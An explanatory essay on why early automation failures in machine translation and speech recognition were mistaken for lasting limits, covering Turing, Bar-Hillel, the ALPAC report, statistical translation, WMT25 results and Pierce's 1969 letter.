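# Early failures of automation that were mistaken for lasting limits

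## What does it mean to say that a machine cannot do something?

Computers now translate documents, take dictation and beat the best human players at chess and Go. For each of these tasks, some well-informed people watched earlier machines fail and concluded that machines would never manage it, or not within any future worth planning for. A premature negative conclusion is a judgement of this kind, drawn from early failures and later overturned. Some critics made such judgements carelessly. Others made careful claims about one machine or technique, which their readers then extended to all machines. To distinguish these cases, we need to know what the critic meant by "cannot".

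The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to what he called arguments from various disabilities in the paper that introduced his imitation game, a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Someone making such an argument grants everything that machines have done so far but adds that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X included being kind, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

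Turing noted that people who said a machine could not do something usually offered no support for the claim. He supposed that they were generalising from experience: "A man has seen thousands of machines in his lifetime." Those machines are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose, and each is useless for a slightly different one, so he concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing thought this reasoning was largely unconscious and compared it to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

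Turing gives the example of English children who decide that everybody speaks English. Their rule works at home but fails abroad, because everyone they have met grew up in the same country. Turing identified small storage as the corresponding common cause of many of the familiar limitations of machines. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare. Someone who had seen ten thousand machines with so little storage would have had little evidence of what a machine with more could do.

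This is a modest argument. Past machines are still good evidence about the next one if it resembles them, and someone who says "never" for poor reasons may still be right. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view.

### Five claims in one sentence

"Machines cannot do X" may express any of these claims:

1. It is logically impossible. No program can tell correctly, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running.
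2. This method cannot do it. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, cannot solve many problems that take several steps in sequence if it must answer at once. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, set that theoretical result beside the much better performance of such models when they write out intermediate steps.
3. It will not happen in the foreseeable future. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government, found no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation.
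4. It is not worth funding. A research council may refuse to pay for a laundry-folding robot because people fold laundry cheaply.
5. Present systems fail at it. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

Different events would prove these claims wrong. One working machine refutes a claim of logical impossibility, but it does not refute a claim about a method if the machine uses a different one. A critic who predicted in 1960 that a project would produce nothing for twenty years was right if the breakthrough came in 1995. The judgement about funding can still be right if a machine works but costs more than the people it replaces. A report that the programs of a given year failed a given test remains true whatever later programs do.

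Turing's paper also shows how a claim about one machine can grow into a claim about all machines. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Douglas Hartree quoted the remark in 1949 and added that it did not rule out electronic equipment that would learn; the machines built or planned in Lovelace's day did not seem to have that property. Turing agreed, but more cautiously said only that Lovelace's evidence had given her no reason to believe that the Engine could originate anything, which is weaker than showing that it could not. He then turned to a variant of the objection, that a machine can "never do anything really new". This variant extends Lovelace's remark about one engine to any machine at any time, without new evidence.

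A report of poor results might turn into a claim of impossibility over several steps. A committee tests a handful of programs and finds their output poor. A reader infers that the technique behind them can do no better, which follows only if these programs were the best that the technique allows. Nobody knows of a rival technique, so the reader concludes that success is not coming, which follows only if people can usually foresee new techniques. A funding body withdraws, which is sensible if both assumptions hold. Ten years later, a journalist cites the withdrawal as proof that experts had found the task impossible, though everything the committee wrote may have been true.

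An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI research, and interest in it, fall sharply after disappointment. The term dates from a 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where researchers warned that pessimism in the field could spread to the press and then lead to funding cuts. A winter can also make the judgment that machines cannot do something look better founded than it was, because with fewer people building machines, earlier failures take longer to overcome.

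Turing suspected that many claims that a machine "cannot" do something were really about consciousness. If someone described a method by which a machine could do the thing, the objector would find the method "really rather base". The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had asked in 1949 for a machine that wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and no test score could meet that demand. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for a similar present-day assumption, that a language model lacks real competence whenever it reaches its answers by a method humans do not use. Translation, dictation and board games are easier to argue about, because people can judge the result without agreeing on what happened inside the machine.

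### What a failed test shows

Of the five claims, "present systems fail at it" is the closest to observation, but failing a test is not the same as lacking an ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish the two using the linguist Noam Chomsky's terms competence and performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. For readers who doubt that a machine can know anything, Millière and Rathkopf define the terms without the word "know". In their version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

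van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give an everyday case: a child fails a test because she does not understand how the question is worded. Reword it and she passes, though she has learned nothing in between. Now add a classmate who has not yet had the lesson. He fails both versions, and next year, after some teaching, he passes. On the first day's mark sheet the two children look the same.

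The girl's knowledge is like an under-elicited capability, which a system already has but does not show under the test conditions. What the boy will know next year is like an immature capability, which present systems lack but would gain with more data, more computing power or better methods. Both differ from a lasting limit, which no later machine or method of the same kind will overcome.

Elicitation means getting a system to perform at its best, through prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. It can reverse a finding about what a system can do. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, where the verb must agree with a subject many words back. One team found that people handled the hardest of these better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen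 put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been given.

Computing time can have the same effect. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal step as often as the tester allows before it answers. One test item concerned someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the word for what was too big, but after more repetitions, with nothing else changed, it favoured "glow sticks".

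A report that a system cannot do something is incomplete without the conditions of the test. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list conditions that a description of a test should include, such as the settings, any auxiliary tools and the computation budget. A single wrong answer is even weaker evidence of inability. It may come from ambiguous wording, an accident of text generation or the software that reads the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Language models' miscounting of the letters in "strawberry" shows why the cause of an error matters. As *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains, a language model receives text in chunks that may each hold several letters, so its miscounting resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning.

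### How far "can" stretches

If every failure might be the test's fault, a defender of the machine could excuse any failure. Philosophers who study ability have worked on where such excuses should stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) separates general from specific ability with the example of a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a ball and racquet, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court without a racquet. A test measures performance in one set of circumstances, while "machines cannot" seems to be a claim about general ability or something broader.

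A traditional definition holds that someone has an ability if she would succeed if she tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this to say that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They reject a looser standard, on which reliable success under one favourable set of conditions is enough. In their counterexample, a model is told to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34. Its answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. Efforts to elicit a capability can therefore go too far, when the tester's help supplies the answer that the system was supposed to find.

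The same worry is harder to resolve when a model is trained further. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or direct adjustment of a model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which a model must acquire through explicit training. That is close to the line between under-elicited and immature. But evaluators also use training to elicit abilities. When a model passes a test after a short course of training, they cannot tell from the pass alone whether the training uncovered an ability or created one, so the line is blurred in practice.

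Tools also blur the claim that a machine cannot do something, because they change what "the machine" refers to. van Duijn and colleagues cite the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which language models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which the models played reasonably well. It may therefore be true that the model cannot play Hanabi by itself, even though the system that includes those steps can.

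Obstacles differ in how much would have to change for them to disappear. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, reports a late proposal by the philosopher David Lewis that being able to do something means facing no obstacle, where an obstacle is a preventer that "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". By this measure, bad wording on a test is a flimsy obstacle. Never having learned Finnish is a sturdier one, since lessons would remove it but rephrasing the question would not. An ape's larynx and nervous system are sturdier still. Garrett objects that the proposal misses a plain kind of inability, since nobody can sit and stand at the same time, yet nothing causes the failure. The objection is fair, and it shows why logical impossibility belongs in a separate class, where there is no obstacle for a better machine to remove.

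The distinction between ability and performance can also support the conclusion that an ability is missing. Firestone pairs two cases from psychology. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects that rest on something, so they drop toys because their hands are clumsy. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since signing does not depend on the vocal tract, this strengthened the case that he lacked the ability, though the evidence came from one animal and one course of teaching. Tests for machines follow similar reasoning, but engineers can build a new machine, which researchers cannot do with a chimpanzee.

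Past claims that a machine could not do something are useful to study when records survive of the written claim, the failure on which the critic based it, and a later outcome that shows whether the critic was right. Machine translation, speech recognition, chess and Go, expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and early neural networks all meet these conditions. In some of these fields, part of the criticism held up. People are more likely to remember claims that proved spectacularly wrong, so famous cases are better evidence of how such judgements go wrong than of how often they do.

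## Why was machine translation declared a dead end, and what changed?

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations. Most of the sentences were about organic chemistry, for example "The quality of coal is determined by calory content." IBM had developed the system with Georgetown University, and the demonstration made the front pages of the *New York Times* and other major American newspapers. The system had only 250 dictionary entries (word stems and endings) and six rules, according to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

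The rules worked on the form and order of words. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose between them by the ending. It translated *ugla* as "angle" and *uglya* as "coal". The dictionary entries had numbered tags for handling word order. Russian puts the words in "major general" in the opposite order. When the program reached the second word and found the tag 110, it looked back for a word with the tag 21 and printed the pair in reverse.

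Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. He forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might be translating in important fields of several languages, and he told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. IBM also noted in its press release that this small fragment of language needed two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, but very few newspapers repeated this.

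The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired the Israeli philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to study the prospects of machine translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on the subject. He estimated that in 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent three million dollars. He toured almost all the major American research centres that autumn and concluded that many of them were working towards a goal they would not reach.

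### The box and the pen

The goal was fully automatic translation as good as an experienced human translator's, with nobody correcting the output. Bar-Hillel (1960) argued against it in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his survey. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finally finds it and is very happy.

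Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without noticing that there was a choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make that choice.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually hoped that context would settle such cases. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had set off much of the research, suggested that a machine could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by examining enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because of what they already know. The story doesn't mention size, but readers know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. Without that knowledge, a machine would gain nothing from examining the whole paragraph or even the whole book.

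Every colleague to whom Bar-Hillel put the argument suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Because the suggestion kept coming up, he added the argument that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all.

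Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might be able to make the same inferences as a person, but he objected that nobody had a serious proposal for making it draw them when a person would. The infinity of facts is no obstacle by itself, since a very simple program can derive every fact about the chairs from one rule of arithmetic. The remaining problem is getting the machine to use the right fact at the right moment, and his evidence on that point was that nobody in 1960 knew how. This is decent evidence about the near future, but we can infer little from it about programs that nobody had yet imagined.

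Bar-Hillel claimed both that fully automatic high-quality translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future and that it was impossible. He opens the appendix by calling it a dream that will not come true "in the foreseeable future", but a page later he says that no "imaginable" program can work out the meaning of "pen" in his example. In the main survey he described his argument as an almost complete demonstration that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", yet when he sums up in the appendix, he again refers to the foreseeable future. Readers could therefore quote him accurately in support of either claim.

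Bar-Hillel also argued that early progress made the remaining work look easier than it was. A Russian sentence of twenty words might start with tens of thousands of possible combinations of English words. If a program settles all but four of the words, and each of those four has three possible renderings, about eighty combinations are left. Many researchers took such a reduction to mean that the job was nearly done. Bar-Hillel called this an example of the "80% fallacy", because he believed the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". People who have worked on large software projects will recognise the growing effort, but he gave no separate support for his claim that some of the work could never be done.

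His practical advice was moderate. He admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occurred, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as some did, a service that promised human quality would need a human editor, so he wanted researchers to develop a partnership of machine and editor that could compete commercially with ordinary translation. He warned against the tempting alternative of a program that always printed the most frequent rendering, producing smooth text that was right perhaps 95% of the time. Readers would have few clues to the mistakes, so the text's low quality would be hidden "in a misleading and soothing disguise".

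In 1971 Bar-Hillel returned to the subject in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation*. He wrote that the ideal of matching a good human translator "has led to a dead end", but he also retracted his earlier use of the term "high quality", saying he had used it in "a much too absolute sense which cannot be seriously justified". A translation that is good enough for one reader in one situation may be poor for another reader, or for the same reader in another situation. He recommended work on machine aids for translators, machine translation with human help, and low-quality translation without help. The phrase "dead end" therefore applied to one standard of quality, and he had conceded that users might reasonably want others.

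### What ALPAC found

By then the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) had done more than any philosopher to settle the field's reputation. The US National Academy of Sciences set it up in April 1964 to advise the three agencies funding the research: the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, later wrote a sceptical letter about speech recognition as well.

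ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) said that machine translation work might merit funding either as good science or because it clearly promised to save money or meet a practical need. The agencies had funded it mostly for practical reasons, so the committee studied translation as a whole to see whether there was a need to meet, and found none. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used only some 300 in an average month.

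The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, ran its main test of quality. He took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book called *Machine and Thought* and drew 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated sentences from 1, "hopelessly unintelligible", to 9, perfectly clear, and no student saw two translations of the same sentence. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, but the averages were far apart, and ratings by eighteen more people who could read Russian led to the same overall conclusion.

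Human editors could repair the output, but the result cost more than human translation. Edited machine translation at the Air Force's centre cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Outside translators charged the Air Force about $33, and the Joint Publications Research Service charged about $22 for work that expert readers judged better.

Unedited output was much cheaper, at $7.63, which saved $13.97 per 1,000 words against the Joint Publications Research Service. But people took about twice as long to read it, and ALPAC valued the lost time at 80 cents per reader. The saving in dollars on 1,000 words with N readers was therefore

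13.97 − 0.80 × N,

which reaches zero between 17 and 18 readers. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most translations. ALPAC counted each copy as a reader and so turned the saving into a loss of more than $120. It is unlikely that 175 people read every word of a typical Soviet article, so this part of the case is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. The comparison with edited output does not depend on it.

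ALPAC then printed samples from four recent systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs", which literally means something like "little sea pigs", as "the maritime piglets". The committee placed sentences from the 1954 demonstration next to these samples and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method. IBM and Georgetown had built the 1954 program to handle a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems faced text that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still experimental prototypes. The comparison is good evidence that the 1954 demonstration had misled people, and ALPAC did call such early results "deceptively encouraging", but it is not evidence that ten years of work had made the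 machines worse.

The committee wrote that useful machine translation, meaning translation without human editing, was not in prospect. It acknowledged that such translation could arrive suddenly but thought this very unlikely. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who agreed that current output was useless without editing but was "convinced that we will some day reach the point" where full automation would be feasible and economical.

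It recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, without judging it by any foreseeable use in translation, and paying for practical improvements such as better glossaries, faster production and reliable measures of quality. Pierce separately proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres. He argued for large-scale work because small experiments "have proved seriously deceptive in the past".

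### How people read it

Very little of this reached the public. ALPAC had assessed whether US agencies should buy machine translation of Russian science, but according to Hutchins, the public and other scientists concluded from it that machine translation was hopeless. Substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years, and an interest in the subject became "almost shameful".

ALPAC shares some of the blame. In its trial of editing machine output, eight translators found editing harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six found no difference. Yet the main text of the report quoted at length a physicist who thought he might as well have started from scratch. The committee also overstated its best-remembered number, reporting that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects over ten years. Hutchins found that the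 total included $1.36 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not consider machine translation, some money for a British group, and $59,000 for ALPAC itself. Much of the Air Force's share had probably gone on computer equipment. He puts the true figure for American research closer to $12 or $13 million.

The ALPAC report did not end every machine translation project at once. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. Others had closed before the report came out, and Georgetown, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963.

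ALPAC was mostly right on the question it studied. Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor and the spending hard to justify, but he faults the committee for considering only the needs of American agencies and scientists and ignoring commerce and the rest of the world, where work continued. Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, similarly points out that ALPAC was making a claim about economics when it said that machines were not competitive with human translators at the time. The commercial system SYSTRAN, whose founder Peter Toma had once worked on the Georgetown project, later showed that a market existed for imperfect translation at the right price. This overturned the popular reading of ALPAC long before any machine translated as well as a person.

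### Translation by counting

All the systems ALPAC examined relied on dictionaries and rules people had written. In 1987 a group at IBM tried to do without the rules. Its members had been working on speech recognition, where they treated a recording as a garbled version of a sentence and looked for the sentence most likely to have produced it. They took the same approach to translation, treating a French sentence as a garbled version of an English one.

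The method is easiest to see with the pen sentence, which needs the opposite direction, from English into French. Call the English sentence E and a possible French translation F. We want the F that is most probable given E. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, says that

P(F|E) = P(E|F) × P(F) / P(E).

The English sentence is fixed, so P(E) is the same for every candidate and we can ignore it. The program chooses the F that makes P(E|F) × P(F) as large as possible. The first factor, the translation model, measures how well the words of the two sentences correspond. The second, the language model, measures how likely F is as a French sentence. The split is useful because the language model can be trained on French text alone, which is far easier to find than text paired with its translation.

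Nobody had to write either model by hand. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both English and French. Their first experiment used 40,000 pairs and the 9,000 most common words of each language. They first assumed that every French word was an equally likely translation of every English word. From this they estimated which words matched in each pair, used those matches to improve the probabilities, and repeated the process. The program eventually paired "the" with *le* and *la*. It also paired "hear" with *bravo*, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

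Their language models were equally simple. A trigram model estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it. To show how much this captures, the group took 38 short English sentences, scrambled the words of each, and had the program find the most probable order. It restored 24 exactly, gave another 8 an order that kept the meaning, and garbled the remaining 6.

In Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen, the French for "pen" is either *parc*, which means a playpen or a park, or *stylo*, a writing pen. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

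| French candidate | Translation model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| La boîte était dans le parc | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| La boîte était dans le stylo | 0.6 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |

The translation model gives *stylo* odds of 12 to 1 over *parc*, because *stylo* nearly always corresponds to "pen" and *parc* seldom does. The language model gives *parc* odds of 200 to 1, because French writers mention things in parks and playpens far more often than things in writing pens. Combined, the odds are about 17 to 1 for *parc*. The program gives the right answer without an encyclopedia or any information about the sizes of objects.

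Bar-Hillel had anticipated that a program might get his sentence right by some arbitrary procedure "whose futility would show itself in the next example". One such example is "The ink was in the pen." In a trigram model, the probability of the last French word depends only on the two words before it, *dans le*, which are the same whether the sentence began with a box or with ink. Nothing else in the comparison changes either, so the program still favours *parc* (playpen) by 17 to 1, which is now the wrong translation.

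A model that took in a few more words would include the reference to ink. Wilks gave a harder example: "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." A Spanish translator must decide whether "several" is masculine (*varios*) or feminine (*varias*). Readers assume it refers to the women, because people who are shot at tend to fall. The sentence mentions both groups, so a program would have to use the connection between shooting and falling to choose between them.

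### Crude force

The IBM group sent its first results to COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics, in 1988. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a 2009 speech by the group's leader, Jelinek, quotes part of an anonymous review of the submission. The reviewer wrote that researchers had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." COLING nevertheless published the group's paper, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), in its proceedings.

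The review shows how people can come to accept an old failure as fact without checking it. People had dropped statistical translation around 1950, when almost no computer-readable text existed. Brown and colleagues thought that this shortage and the weakness of early computers had been the real obstacles, whatever theoretical objections people had raised. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster. Turing had similarly blamed small storage for machines' supposed disabilities in general.

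Wilks was a more careful critic and based his argument on results. By 1993 the IBM system was translating about 40% of sentences acceptably by statistics alone. In tests supervised by the US defence research agency DARPA, it did significantly worse than SYSTRAN on texts new to both. To improve it, the IBM group had started to add grammatical tables and other linguistic knowledge of the kind it had once expected to do without. Wilks compared this to the folk tale of stone soup, in which the stone gets the credit but the other ingredients supply the flavour. He concluded that there was a limit to what pure statistics could achieve and that the IBM group had in effect admitted it.

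Wilks had good reason to think that trigrams could not go much further. A vocabulary of 9,000 words allows 729 billion three-word sequences and about 6.6 quadrillion four-word sequences, most of which will never appear in any collection of text. He judged that even four-word sequences would take too much computation. He conceded that any regularity in language, including the one about soldiers and women, must leave statistical traces in a large enough collection, but he did not think anyone could exploit them. He wrote that generating whole novels would be trivial with chains 75,000 words long, but that chains of more than three words were "just not practical".

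This judgement was sound for tables of counts, but it failed as a forecast because a later technique used long contexts without storing a count for every sequence. In the mid-2010s researchers replaced the tables with neural networks, which represent words and sentences as lists of numbers and adjust those numbers during training. Words that occur in similar settings get similar numbers, so what a network learns from sentences about boxes also applies to crates, even in sequences that were not in its training data. The networks could also use the whole sentence at once, and later whole documents. Google began moving its translation service to this method in 2016. Large language models came next. They learn mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and current ones accept inputs well over 75,000 words long.

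### Machine translation now

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparison. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. The organisers made the test harder than before by setting whole documents instead of single sentences and, where they had enough material, keeping the texts that a program predicted would be most difficult to translate. For 15 language pairs, professional annotators judged the systems' output alongside human translations of the same texts.

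The human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 pairs. In the other 9, the annotators rated at least one machine above the human translator. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model that Google has since replaced, beat the other systems in 14 pairs. In Carroll's experiment, by contrast, the worst human translation had scored more than a point and a half above the best machine translation.

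These results do not mean that machines now translate better than the best translators. Human translations vary in quality, and one made for a test may not be the best a person can do. One of Carroll's three human translations scored almost a full point below the others. How easy some kinds of text were to translate also depended on which examples the organisers chose. Literary texts were the easiest, although ALPAC had thought machines probably unsuited to literature. However, the English literary text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction website. Speech was the hardest, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that already contained errors.

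Automatic scoring was unreliable too. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in all but one language pair under automatic scoring, but dropped considerably when people judged the translations. A claim that machines have caught up with human translators therefore needs evidence from human judges, just as ALPAC needed Carroll's students to support its claim that machines had not caught up.

Six specialised sets of tests showed that the best systems still struggle with non-standard writing, complicated sentences, technical terms and, in some language pairs, the choice of grammatical gender, which was the difficulty in Wilks's sentence about the soldiers. The organisers of a separate terminology task at WMT (2025) describe general translation between widely used languages as nearly human in quality, but consider the translation of scientific, financial and legal texts "far from being solved". The *Findings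 of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2025), which cover translation and four other kinds of problem in 30 languages, show that language models' results also differ substantially from one language to another.

Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could do the job. He had assumed that somebody would have to write an encyclopedia and enter it into the machine. Nobody did, but language models acquired much of what it would have contained, including the facts about boxes and pens, as a by-product of learning to predict text.

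His premise, that good translation needs knowledge of the world, has held up much better. Wilks still cited it in support of his own side in 1993, when he was arguing against the IBM group. Recent results are also consistent with it. Dranch (2025) notes in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, whose engines are built specifically for translation, scored below large language models on every task. The language models' broader training may have taught them more about what texts describe, but they also tend to be larger and to learn from far more text, which could also explain their higher scores. Sentences like the one about the ink give a more direct test, because changing one object changes the right answer. A system that passes many of these tests has something that functions as knowledge of how big things are.

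Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth mistakes has also become more relevant. The organisers of the specialised tests at WMT caution that a wrong translation can be fluent, appear among seemingly perfect ones, and be "seriously misleading". In 1966 the errors were hard to miss, and a reader who came across the maritime piglets knew to check the Russian. Today's errors are rarer, and a reader who does not know the original language is much less likely to notice them.

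## Why was speech recognition judged out of reach?

In 1952 Bell Telephone Laboratories built Audrey, a machine that recognised the ten spoken digits if the speaker paused between them. Its electronics filled a six-foot rack. IEEE's *Speech Recognition*, a set of slides from a 2021 talk, puts Audrey's accuracy at 97% for one speaker. At that rate it would get a seven-digit telephone number right about 80% of the time (0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81). *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021) puts the accuracy at 90% and adds that the machine worked only for its inventor. At 90%, it would get a telephone number right less than half the time.

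Audrey failed on new voices because it identified each spoken digit by comparing its formants, the frequencies at which a vowel's energy peaks, with stored patterns. Formants also depend on the size and shape of the speaker's throat and mouth, so one person's "five" could be closer to the stored pattern for another digit than to the stored "five".

Fifteen years later the machines could do little more. IBM's 1961 Shoebox recognized 16 words, and a newer IBM device recognized only the words "one" to "nine". In March 1967, *Science News* called such hardware promising but a long way from a computer that could understand sentences.

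### Pierce's letter

In October 1969, John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs who had chaired ALPAC, published a two-page letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In it he made a scientific claim and an economic one, and attacked the people in the field.

Pierce based his scientific claim on how people listen. He argued that they do not pick out each sound or word distinctly, but have a general sense of what a conversation is about and guess the rest. Furui (2015), in an article also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises one of Pierce's examples, in which a native speaker of English on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. The same sound reaches both, so the difference must lie in what they know. Pierce concluded that a general phonetic typewriter, a machine that types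 whatever anyone says, was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's.

Pierce's argument is much like Bar-Hillel's about the box in the pen, applied to sound. It is also conditional, since Pierce did not say that machines could never have such knowledge. In the letter's summary he wrote only that general-purpose recognition "seems far away". The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. Even if people rely on guessing, a machine might manage with less knowledge and better measurement of the sound, at least in a quiet room.

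Pierce granted that machines could reach about 95% accuracy with small vocabularies and few speakers, but he saw no good commercial use for that. People already controlled computers well enough with keyboards, cards and tapes.

Pierce was much ruder about the researchers. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's obituary of the IBM researcher, quotes these remarks at length. Pierce compared the field's appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and wrote that most people in it behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He called their work "an experience, not an experiment", saying that they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failure.

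This complaint about the field's standards could be true without the scientific claim that speech recognition was hard, and vice versa. An administrator deciding whether to fund the work had less reason to separate the two, since both seemed to support the same decision.

### A draft reply

John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, had a draft reply in his computer files, dated 29 November 1969. It is plainly unfinished: one sentence breaks off in the middle of a word, and dots stand where Pierce's job title should be. McCarthy (presumably the main author, though the draft says "we") agreed that speakers often leave out sounds, and that typing what they said in standard English often takes understanding. He gave four reasons for carrying on anyway:

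1. Nobody yet knew how much English a machine could transcribe from sounds and syntax alone.
2. A phonetic transcript of what someone actually said might be good enough for people to read or for another program to process.
3. Only certain messages make sense when a person is talking to a computer, and the program can use the same restrictions that a human listener would.
4. Research on meaning was also advancing, though even more slowly, and engineers could connect it to speech recognition when it was ready.

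McCarthy reported that a PDP-10, a large computer of the day, could recognise a vocabulary of 100 words at the speed of speech with 95% accuracy. He agreed with Pierce that this was not good enough. (At 95% per word, a ten-word command is fully correct only about 60% of the time.) But he thought that ten times the computing power, a few years of better programming and a display of the recognised words might make speech useful for limited purposes, such as controlling a shared computer.

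He was roughly right about the product but expected it too soon. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), speech recognition first came to a personal computer in 1984, when the British Apricot let people open files and run programs by spoken command.

McCarthy conceded that experimental results were often obscure and that this was often the experimenter's fault, but he also blamed the youth of computer science, which had not yet settled what a good experiment was. Pierce had presented the letter as an appeal to researchers, but he had already ended the speech work at his own laboratory, and McCarthy suspected that the letter was meant for the people who funded research.

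### ARPA tries anyway

Furui links the end of the Bell Labs work to the letter and adds that the work resumed some years later, when the researcher Itakura came from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report, because for about a decade most American companies and universities either worked on very small problems or avoided the subject. Still, two large American projects began within three years of the letter.

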